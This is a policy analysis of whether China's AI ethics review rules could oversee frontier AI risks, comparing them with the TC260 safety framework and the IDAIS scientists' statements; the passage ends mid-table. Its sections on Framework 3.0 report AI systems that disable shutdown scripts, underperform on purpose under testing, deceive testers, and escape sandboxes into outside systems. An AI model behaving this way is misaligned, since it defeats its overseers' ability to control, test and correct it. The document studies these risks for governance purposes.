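# Whether Chinese ethics review could become a channel for frontier AI safety oversight

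## How Chinese ethics review works and what frontier oversight would require

In Chinese ethics review, a committee assesses a research or development project for ethical risk before it starts and at intervals while it runs. Since April 2026, artificial intelligence has had its own rules for this, the AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Service Measures (Trial), or 2026 AI Measures. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) issued them with nine other bodies. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) described them as the country's first dedicated regulations of this kind. They cover AI research and development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development.

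Much of the appeal of using ethics review to oversee the most advanced AI models, which could slip out of human control or help someone cause mass harm, is that it starts with the project plan. Most Chinese AI rules take hold only when a service reaches the public. According to the law firm survey *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms bind companies that push content to users, and the 2023 rules on synthetic media bind companies that offer generated text, voices or images as an online service, together with their technical suppliers. A company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own use offers no such service. *AI Safety in China #4*, a 2023 newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, called review during research and development unusual among Chinese regulations. It said such review might become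 an important tool for AI safety, depending on how strictly officials enforced it.

Chinese AI ethics policy also shares some vocabulary with frontier safety. The 2026 AI Measures include "controllable and trustworthy" AI among their principles, and 中国电子信息产业发展研究院's *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025), a report from a research institute under the industry ministry, lists loss of control as one of five kinds of AI ethics risk. But officials cited other harms when they explained the new rules. 工业和信息化部科技司's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), from the industry ministry's science and technology department, cites algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives discrimination and emotional dependence as the reasons for piloting the system in selected provinces. Using the review to address frontier risks would extend it beyond the purposes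 officials have stated.

### From policy to rules

The system dates to March 2022, when the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022). The *Opinions* made universities, hospitals and companies responsible for managing the ethics of their own research. They also ordered the creation of a list of high-risk research and called for outside experts to check the reviews of anything on it. They named AI, along with the life sciences and medicine, as a field that needed its own norms.

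The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) turned this policy into a procedure for all sciences. The ministry and nine other bodies, including the Central Military Commission's science and technology committee, adopted the Measures in September 2023, and they took effect on 1 December. An annex lists seven kinds of research that need a second review by outside experts, known as expert re-review. Four are in biology and medicine, such as basic research that alters the genes of human embryos, and three concern AI. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024) credits the Measures with creating expert re-review, though the Party and government offices had outlined it in 2022.

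In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构*, 赵 (2025), a law scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, found early reviews that were formalistic or existed only on paper. 赵 attributed this to uncertainty about what the review is for. Its standards are social norms that nobody can enforce as law, and its outcome is a judgement on whether a piece of research is reasonable. 赵 argued that rules that leave the review's purpose unclear also end up vague about scope, standards and procedure.

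In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft that covered only AI, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). Eleven bodies backed the draft. Ten backed the final version, after the culture ministry and the financial regulator left the group and the education ministry joined. The final version also narrowed the required risk assessment, which matters for frontier risks. The draft required applicants to assess risks from the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, while the final text covers only the risks of its expected application. The industry ministry gave no reason for the cut in its published explanation.

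The ten bodies dated their notice 20 March 2026 and released it on 2 April, according to GMT8 Press' reprint, *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments*. The 2026 AI Measures adapt the general procedure to AI by rewriting the scope, the application papers, the points for reviewers to examine and the conditions for a simplified review. They also add a chapter on services and promotion, with support for smaller companies. The three entries on the re-review list (systems that merge human and machine, systems that can sway public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems in dangerous settings) repeat the AI entries of 2023 almost word for word, so the duty to seek a second review for such projects dates from December 2023.

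Much of the review system is still being built. Under the pilot programme of May 2026, provinces are drafting detailed rules, helping organisations to set up committees and experimenting with service centres, which are outside bodies that review projects on commission. In August the industry ministry was organising trial reviews in several cities, according to 姜 (2026), in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*. The national society for science and technology ethics that the 2022 Opinions had called for held its founding meeting only in late November 2026. One of the guests, the academic Jiang Xiaojuan, said that ethics has plenty of consensus but too little action because its principles come without concrete measures, as 刘 (2026) reported in *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*.

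### Legal rank and the two ministries

The 2023 Measures and the 2026 AI Measures are trial rules, not statutes. Groups of ministries and other central bodies issued them by notice, on the authority of the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, which China's legislature passed. They may not even be formal departmental rules, but "normative documents", which rank lower in Chinese law. The science ministry's website files the 2023 text under what looks like the abbreviation for normative documents, but neither text states its rank, so this is an inference.

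Because the ethics review rules rank low in the legal hierarchy, ministries can amend them without going to the legislature. They can adjust the re-review list whenever they see a need, so they could add frontier models to it without a new law. The drawback of the low rank is that the 2026 AI Measures carry no penalties of their own. *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from the European standards liaison project SESEC, points out that officials must punish violations under existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data. SESEC also notes that an October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI, including on its unethical use. The amendment gives AI ethics some basis in statute, but only in general terms.

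Legal rank is also a poor guide to political weight. The science ministry (科技部) issued the 2023 Measures with a notice, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), that records the consent of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a body directly under the Party's Central Committee. The March 2026 notice does not record the Commission's consent.

The science ministry guides ethics supervision across all fields. It runs the national platform on which organisations register their ethics committees and listed projects, and does the daily work of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, the senior advisory and coordinating body. The industry ministry, working with other departments, is in charge of AI ethics governance, coordinates emergency reviews and interprets the 2026 AI Measures. The two ministries draw up the AI re-review list together. The science ministry published the list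 alone under the 2023 Measures, so the industry ministry, whose job includes growing the AI industry, has gained a say over which projects go to outside experts for review. Other ministries supervise their own sectors, and each province names a department to supervise everyone else. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates public AI services, signed the 2026 AI Measures but has no special task under them.

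### One project's path

Suppose a company plans to build software that ranks job applicants. The project leader applies to the company's ethics committee, or to a service centre if the company has no committee able to review the project, and submits a project plan, a risk assessment with emergency measures, and a signed promise to respect research ethics. The committee decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use. In the general procedure, at least five members meet, and within 30 days of acceptance they approve the project, require revision and another review, or reject it. If the company were instead planning something on the re-review list, such as a system that decides without a doctor which emergency patients to treat first, it would then have to apply to its province for expert re-review. (Enterprises owned by the central government apply to a ministry.) The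 province convenes outside experts, who check whether the committee's first opinion was lawful and reasonable and respond within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on their view. Follow-up reviews take place no more than about 12 months apart, or six for listed projects, and the committee can use them to suspend or end the work.

For the middle step, the unofficial English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* has "approval after modification". The Chinese text has a fresh review after modification, which gives the committee a second look before any work begins. Geopolitechs also compares the system to the regulation of medicines. The comparison fits the repeated checks on a running project but not the approval decision. A state agency licenses a drug, whereas a project that is not on the re-review list needs approval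 only from the developer's own committee or from a centre the developer has commissioned.

### Four terms from frontier AI safety

The 2026 AI Measures contain none of the terms researchers usually use to discuss the gravest AI risks. One of these terms is "frontier model", which means a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4V, which reads images as well as text, was a frontier model in autumn 2023, when a Tsinghua University team tested it for weaknesses, but it has long since stopped being one.

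Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. This would happen if, for example, an autonomous agent hid a harmful aim from its operators until they could no longer stop it. Twenty-four researchers, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, warned of this kind of deception in a 2023 article that Concordia AI summarised. Catastrophic misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, for instance when a terrorist group uses a model to help develop a weapon of mass destruction. Scientists from China, the United States, Britain, Canada and Europe singled out that example when they met in England the same year.

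A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would make loss of control or catastrophic misuse possible. Testers might use a version of the model with its refusals removed, have it coach a novice through producing a pathogen, and ask biologists to judge whether the advice would get the novice past the points where beginners usually fail. A draft Chinese standard of October 2023 instead checked what a model would say to an ordinary user. Testers put 1,000 questions to a generative AI service, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. A model could easily pass by refusing dangerous requests, even if it had the knowledge to fulfill them. Such refusals can be easy to remove. Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara trained openly available models to produce harmful content with 100 malicious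 examples and one hour on a single graphics processor, and the models stayed largely as useful as before.

### A yardstick in four parts

The 2026 AI Measures contain no standard for judging whether ethics review could oversee risks of this kind. The following sections therefore use criteria developed for this analysis, which have no basis in Chinese law. An oversight channel must cover the right projects, require the right evidence and be able to stop work in time. It also needs competent, independent reviewers backed by sanctions.

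To reach the right projects, ethics review would have to apply whenever a developer builds a frontier model, even with no particular use in mind and no plan to release it. This is difficult for rules that sort projects by application, because a general-purpose model can serve thousands of applications, both harmless and harmful. The evidence would also need to include results from dangerous-capability evaluations of the model itself. A plan written before training can describe the data, methods and intended users, but it cannot include those results, and developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

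That makes timing a requirement too. Reviewers would need to make a binding decision before each step that sharply raises risk: a very large training run, internal deployment, and making the model available for outsiders to download. A refusal after that last step would achieve little, because nobody can recall the copies. Reviewers would also need to understand evaluation results well enough to notice what is missing, and they could not depend on the developer for their position or income. A developer that ignored their decision would have to face consequences.

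Chinese scientists have asked governments for much the same. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, also of Tsinghua, helped convene the 2023 meeting in England. According to Concordia AI's summary, its joint statement called on states to register models above a capability threshold, require third-party audits, make developers share their risk assessments, and agree on red lines that would require a system to be terminated if crossed.

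Meeting one requirement well does not make up for failing another. An excellent panel cannot help with a project it never reviews, and complete test results cannot inform the release decision if they arrive after release. A review that met only the first requirement would still have some value, because listed projects go onto the national registration platform, so the ministries would at least know who was building what.

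## The risks named by China's safety framework and by Chinese scientists

The risks that the 2026 AI Measures leave out are named elsewhere in Chinese policy, mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published a new version of the Framework every September since 2024. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) came out on 9 September 2024, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) announced the third version on 14 September 2026. The Framework classifies AI risks, matches them with technical countermeasures and recommends measures for governments and companies.

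TC260 drafted version 3.0 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, working with research institutes, companies and the Administration's own data and technology centre. The industry ministry, which is in charge of AI ethics governance, did not lead the work. Because one regulator oversees the list of grave risks and another runs ethics review, a plan to use ethics review against those risks would probably need both regulators.

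An earlier document, the Global AI Governance Initiative, mentions both human control and ethics review. Xi Jinping announced it in October 2023, and TC260 presents the Framework as a way of carrying it out. According to Concordia AI's summary, the Initiative told developers to ensure that AI always stays under human control, called for joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and noted the importance of building an ethics review system. The summary lists these as separate points and does not present ethics review as the means of keeping AI under control.

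### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

The first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework appeared in version 1.0, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The drafters could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, "seek external power" and end up competing with humans for control. Evaluators can test parts of this, for instance by giving a model the means to copy its files to another machine and watching what it does, but they have no accepted test for self-awareness.

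The 2025 version kept the scenario and added a cause for it, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. It also added a governance principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, discussed the new version in a commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website. China Daily (2025) reported that Wang thought the core aim had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance.

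The principle came with some engineering advice. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to a new appendix on trustworthy AI that lists human control first. Under the appendix, people should keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages of a system. For extreme situations, the drafters suggested "one-click control" and circuit breakers, which cut a system off when something goes badly wrong. Both work only if the system does not interfere with them, and the 2026 version raises doubts about whether that condition holds.

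Version 2.0 also warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". This refers to catastrophic misuse, in which people lose control over dangerous knowledge while the AI still does what its user asks. The framework warned that extremists and terrorists could get such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them to build its answer. It proposed, among other countermeasures, keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data. That would limit what a model learns in training but do little about the documents it looks up afterwards.

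Version 2.0 predicts that openly released models will make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. As a remedy, it calls for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others built on it. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying, and it would not stop anyone from deliberately retraining a sound model for harm.

"Ethics" had a narrower meaning in this version. Sheehan and Singer mention new risks to scientific ethics in biology and genetics as biological information becomes easier to get, and growing emotional dependence on AI that imitates people. Chinese officials also cite emotional dependence as a harm when they explain ethics review. The biological risk is closer to catastrophic misuse, since the same information can help someone make a weapon.

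### Version 3.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats these risks as purely hypothetical. Its preface says that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that it already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that in turn build better ones. The preface calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of this trend will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it.

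The preface sets no threshold or duty for self-improvement. Companies can do such work entirely in-house, where rules for services offered to the public would not cover it, but ethics review could in principle catch it if the project counts as one that needs review.

Item 2.1.1(d), the passage most useful to an evaluator, covers models whose behaviour departs from what people expect. According to TC260, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security protections to finish a task. It may even deceive the people testing it, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A model can do these things without self-awareness or a leap in intelligence. TC260 lists this behaviour as an inherent risk of models, alongside hallucination (confident but false output) and malicious instructions hidden in a model's input.

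A box beside the item gives examples from industry reports, without naming the models. Some models that were told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done, to get a more favourable result. In another case, a model trying to raise its test score used flaws in its environment to escape isolation and break into real outside systems.

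The Straits Times reported two incidents from the summer of 2026 that resemble the last example. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the company had to investigate. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute. Because Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, Chinese regulators cannot treat this as a problem only with American models.

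The drafters conclude that such behaviour could defeat safety constraints and human intervention, and that it calls the validity of safety evaluation into question. Any oversight body that receives clean test results would therefore also need to know whether the testers had looked for signs that the model was holding back.

Item 2.2.3 covers cyberattacks. TC260's drafters write that AI lets people with little skill launch complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that attackers could even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. They add that defences relying on fixed rules and known samples may fail structurally. These risks involve misuse by a human attacker. The drafters then describe an agent that is given a legitimate task but oversteps the rules, forms the intention to attack by itself and carries out the attack. In severe cases, they write, this could cause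 large-scale incidents without warning. Here the user has done nothing wrong, so reviewers who ask only who will use a system, and for what, would find no fault with the project.

Principle 1.5, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, contains the general policy response. It names runaway agent behaviour as a prominent risk and calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, so that AI always remains under human control. That list does not include ethics review. Elsewhere, the principles call for timely action against risks to human survival and development, and for active research into shared norms on catastrophic AI risks. The same opening passage gives first priority to promoting AI innovation.

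Safeguards are supposed to match the grade of the risk. Principle 1.2 names three dimensions for grading: the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Appendix 1 covers the grading principles. Version 2.0 had already introduced a scheme with much the same factors, and Sheehan and Singer called that scheme high-level and a bit bureaucratic. A powerful frontier model still inside its developer's laboratory has no public setting and very few users, so only its level of intelligence would raise its grade. To identify danger before release, regulators would have to give that dimension a lot of weight or let it decide the grade alone.

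Agents get a risk management framework of their own in Appendix 2, the longest of the three appendices. The main text divides their risks into misuse of identities and permissions, faulty reasoning and planning, compromised tools, and memory that someone has corrupted or stolen. These categories suit a company that is putting an agent to work and wants to know which permissions to give it. They say less about the model underneath. (The cyberspace regulator had issued separate guidelines for agents in May.)

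In its introduction to the risk classes, version 3.0 of the framework puts AI's effects on ethical norms and the possibility of AI escaping human control in the same class, called derivative risks, along with effects on society, culture and the environment. Supporters of a wider ethics review could cite this grouping. The entry on robots also lists the lack of ethical guidelines for machines that care for people or keep them company as a concern. But ethics review does not appear in any of the document's headings, including those for governance measures and for safe research and development, so any part it plays is a detail inside one of those chapters.

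### Guidance that regulators can still use

As Wen Yuheng, who teaches at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained on state television, the Framework is not compulsory, but regulators can measure companies against it (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Wen added that companies that follow the guidance will earn more trust from users. In the English excerpts, China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen argued against looking for a fixed balance between safety and innovation and said that the specific risks found along the way should determine the level of safety measures.

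Officials and researchers close to the drafting have described how this might work. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described an evaluation system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators re-examine some cases and make spot checks. Testing would continue throughout a system's life and change as the technology does. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, said regular professional testing was still urgently needed to detect contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails.

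Technical standards are a firmer way to put the framework into practice. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States does with its own voluntary framework.

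Moving quickly does not determine which risks get priority. Version 2.0 of the Framework covered nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer note that controlling politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules. The labelling standards fit that pattern. Sheehan and Singer also judged, in October 2025, that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. An ethics committee could use item 2.1.1(d) as a checklist now, but the Framework does not require it to do so or require the developer to supply the answers.

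### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese scientists have been more specific than the Framework about what governments should require. Many of their proposals come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started this series of meetings in 2023 with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Each of the five meetings so far has ended with a joint statement.

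The participants first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives their demands in full, including the registration, outside audits and red lines already compared with ethics review. Registration would cover the creation, sale and use of models above a capability threshold, along with open-source copies and derivatives. Governments would monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. Developers would spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and public funders would support research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

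The English and Chinese texts differ on one important point. In the English text, developers of the most advanced models "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction", during training and before deployment, that their systems will not cross the red lines. In the Chinese text, they must prove this to obtain the regulators' approval, which is close to requiring a licence. Expert re-review, by contrast, leaves the final decision with the committee.

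Participants defined the red lines at the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five, which the signatories called non-exhaustive. No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and take part. None should act to increase its own power unduly. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. None should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Finally, none should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross the other red lines.

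Most of these lines concern what a system can do, whatever its developer intended. A model built to write software could cross the line on cyberattacks without anyone planning it. The line on deception protects the tests for the others, and the models described in the 2026 Framework that deliberately did worse under evaluation come close to the behaviour it covers. The Beijing signatories put the burden on developers to show convincingly, through rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. They also wanted countries to require registration of training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so a government would learn about a model before it exists.

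IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the September 2024 meeting in Venice, addresses what governments should do if prevention fails. It proposes emergency preparedness agreements under which national safety authorities would commit to registering models, reporting incidents and drawing up contingency plans. The authorities would also agree on tripwires, which are warning signs fixed in advance that call for a response. An international body would bring these authorities together.

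The Venice statement also contains the proposal closest to China's expert re-review. Developers of models above an early-warning threshold would write a safety case, a structured and quantitative argument that the design is safe, of the kind other safety-critical industries use. States could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it. China's re-review also involves outside experts before the developer can take the next step, but a project's type triggers it, and the experts check the first committee's opinion. Under the Venice proposal, the model's capabilities would trigger the review, and the experts would judge evidence about the model and could withhold approval themselves.

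The next meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception and loss of control. According to IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the signatories stressed that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to keep them safe and under control. They called for mandatory safety evaluations and for monitoring before and after release, for red lines that outsiders can verify, and for research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes a shift from earlier statements, which had placed most of the risks in the future. TC260 made a similar shift fourteen months later, though nothing shows that it took this from the scientists.

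The London statement of April 2026 dealt with misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in both languages. The signatories forecast that groups and individuals with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow more slowly. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, above all for models that anyone can download. They asked for a legal compact because they did not want to rely on voluntary commitments alone.

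The London signatories argued that oversight of biological risks from AI could have tiers like the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, where more dangerous organisms require stricter containment. Under their proposal, the authorities would get early access to evaluate systems that might give substantial help with biological weapons, so that developers do not make the important judgements alone. This idea might fit into China's ethics review more easily than some of the others, because that review has roots in the life sciences and medicine, although the signatories did not make that connection.

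None of the statements from Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London mentions ethics review, and neither does the organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement. The Venice statement comes closest, saying that states can help institute "ethical norms for AI engineering", for example by giving engineers a personal duty to protect the public, like the duty doctors and lawyers have. This concerns professional conduct and involves no committee or project approval. In these statements, Chinese scientists have repeatedly asked for registration, outside testing and the power to stop a system, but have not proposed that the existing ethics review provide them.

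### The signatories and their access to government

Officials listen to several of the Chinese signatories. Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, signed the statements from all five meetings, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu, helped found the series. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has served on a United Nations advisory body on AI, joined at Ditchley. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Concordia AI reports that Xue also sat on the science ministry's expert committee for AI governance in 2023, which gives at least one signatory a direct link to a ministry that helps draw up the re-review list.

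MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Yao, Xue and Zeng are also among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under the state planning agency, publicly confirmed that the association's founders had the government's support. The association has no regulatory powers of its own to turn the scientists' red lines into requirements.

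The Beijing signatories also include people from industry, such as Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Their signatures show that people who build large models in China were willing to endorse capability limits in principle. The signatures do not bind their companies, however, and the text does not specify who would decide that a model had exceeded those limits.

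It is hard to establish how much of this reaches policy. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials. IDAIS, which organised the meeting, says the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but does not name them or report any promise.

People outside the Dialogues who work closer to the government have given similar warnings. Zheng Nanning, a former university president who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, said at a conference that July that AI was showing a capacity to improve itself and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control" once it ran its own training. The preface to version 3.0 raises the same worry in similar terms. According to Concordia AI, Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, warned at the same conference that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological,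 radiological and nuclear weapons. Yu's academy is a think tank under the industry ministry, so the ministry has a source of advice on catastrophic misuse within its own system.

### Xi's speech and the party press

Xi Jinping gave the keynote address at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, held from 17 to 20 July 2026, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The Straits Times reported that Xi said the authorities should pay close attention to both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, and that AI should "always remain under human control". The Framework also sorts risks into "intrinsic" and "derivative", so the head of state was using a technical committee's vocabulary.

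The line about human control was already in the Initiative that Xi announced in October 2023, almost a year before the first Framework. A vice minister of science and technology repeated it at the AI safety summit in Britain that November, and Premier Li Qiang made the same point in Shanghai in 2025. Its repetition in 2026 confirms that the leadership stands by the goal but is weak evidence of a change in policy.

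*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, has published a more alarming essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It described frontier models as already showing signs of escaping human constraints, and raised the possibility that an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, could threaten human survival.

The speech and the journal essay create no legal duties, and the reported remarks name no responsible agency, capability threshold or deadline. A 2022 order on ethics review had more effect. It called for a list of high-risk research, and the ministries had adopted one eighteen months later. Nobody has published a comparable order for frontier models. The remarks may still help an official who wants to add such models to the re-review list, because the proposal would now echo the country's leader, but an official who would rather wait can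 quote the same leaders on the importance of development.

A firmer commitment could appear in legislation. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law. However, research on a law is some way from a draft that regulates frontier models.

Some official concern is also about foreign models rather than Chinese developers. On 13 September, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. Chinese ethics review cannot cover models developed in the United States. The obvious response to that threat is stronger cyber defence, so officials could take cyber risk very seriously without asking more of Chinese laboratories.

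### Where each risk appears

The table gives clear examples for each risk and is not a complete list.

| Risk | Official and party documents | Statements by scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Framework 1.0, Framework 2.0, Framework 3.0, Xi's July 2026 speech, *Qiushi* essay | Ditchley 2023, Beijing 2024, Venice 2024, Shanghai 2025, London 2026 |
| Autonomous action against rules or instructions | Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 (as a future scenario), Framework 3.0 (with reported cases) | Beijing 2024, Shanghai 2025 |
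| Weapons misuse | Framework 2.0 | Ditchley 2023, Beijing 2024, London 2026 (biological) |
| Cyber misuse | Framework 3.0 | Beijing 2024 (autonomous attacks), London 2026 |
| Self-improvement | Framework 3.0, *Qiushi* essay | Beijing 2024 |

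## Which frontier AI projects the review rules reach

Two provisions of the 2026 AI Measures, rather than TC260's Framework or the scientists' statements, determine whether a Chinese developer has to apply for ethics review. Article 2 sets out which projects need a first review, and it is broad enough to cover almost any frontier model. The re-review list sets out which of those projects must also go to outside experts. It is narrower, and the frontier models on it qualify mostly because they can influence public opinion, regardless of their other capabilities.

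### Article 2

Article 2 of the 2026 AI Measures lists the ethical risks that bring an AI project under review, including those to public order and to life and health. The Chinese wording makes the article broader than the list suggests. The word 可能 ("may") means that no particular likelihood of harm is required, and 等 ("and the like") after the list of harms lets a committee count kinds of harm not listed.

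Catastrophic misuse fits this wording easily. A pandemic from an engineered pathogen threatens life and health, and a large cyberattack threatens public order. Loss of control fits less directly, because the harm depends on what a system does once people can no longer stop it. A sceptic could also argue that a failed shutdown is a technical fault, not an ethical risk.

The legal definition of ethical risk gives that argument little support. The 2026 AI Measures do not define the term, and Article 35 refers such gaps to the science ministry's 2023 Measures. Article 52 of the 2023 Measures defines an ethical risk as a risk in scientific and technological activity identified from an ethical perspective. This is close to circular, but it excludes nothing. Article 15 of the 2026 Measures also requires reviewers to examine controllability, so the Measures evidently treat control over a system as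 an ethical matter.

The rules on simplified review also suggest that the threshold is low. As few as two committee members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of everyday life. If Article 2 covered only serious risks, such a project would not need a review.

SESEC goes further, describing the Measures as a framework for "all" AI activities and leaving out the condition about risk. Jiang, in *China to impose 'ethics reviews' on research covering humans, animals and AI*, reported that the 2023 rules subjected research involving data and algorithms, both critical to large language models, to review. Such research is likely to need review, but the 2023 Measures mention data and algorithms in Article 15, which covers what a committee checks, and not in Article 2, which covers which projects it must check.

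Officials in Chongqing have come closer to the "all" reading. *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), the city science and technology bureau's guidance for organisations and researchers, lists the management, development, supply and use of AI as a category needing review, separate from the general category for projects that may pose ethical risks. A frontier developer there would find it hard to argue that its work needs no review.

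The 2023 Measures also require review of research with human participants regardless of risk, and they include activities that use personal information in this category. Text collected from the internet to train a frontier model nearly always contains personal information, so a training run might need review for this reason alone. The developer could argue that people do not become research participants just because their old posts end up in a dataset. The wording of the Measures partly supports both readings.

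Location matters more than nationality under Article 2, which covers work inside China's borders (境内). That term excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, according to the translator's notes to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's 2025 draft. A Chinese company that trained a model in a foreign data centre could argue that the training run fell outside the rules. The argument would be weak if staff in Beijing designed the run and controlled it remotely, because much of the development would have happened in China. Before a joint project with foreign partners begins, the 2023 Measures require the review prescribed by each partner's country.

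The main weakness of this trigger is that developers apply it to themselves. Under Article 9 of the 2023 Measures, an organisation first assesses a project's ethical risks, using a method and guidance from its ethics committee. The project leader applies for review if the assessment puts the project within the scope of the rules. A team that sees no ethical risk in its model has no reason to apply, and its committee may never review the model.

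### The three entries on the re-review list

In its explanation of the rules, the industry ministry's science and technology department gives the wording of all three entries. The short names in the table are not official.

| Short name | Chinese wording | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Human–machine entry | 对人类主观行为、心理情绪和生命健康等具有较强影响的人机融合系统的研发 | Research and development of human–machine integration systems with a fairly strong influence on people's subjective behaviour, emotions, life and health, and the like |
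| Opinion entry | 具有舆论社会动员能力和社会意识引导能力的算法模型、应用程序及系统的研发 | Research and development of algorithmic models, applications and systems with the ability to mobilise public opinion and society and the ability to guide social consciousness |
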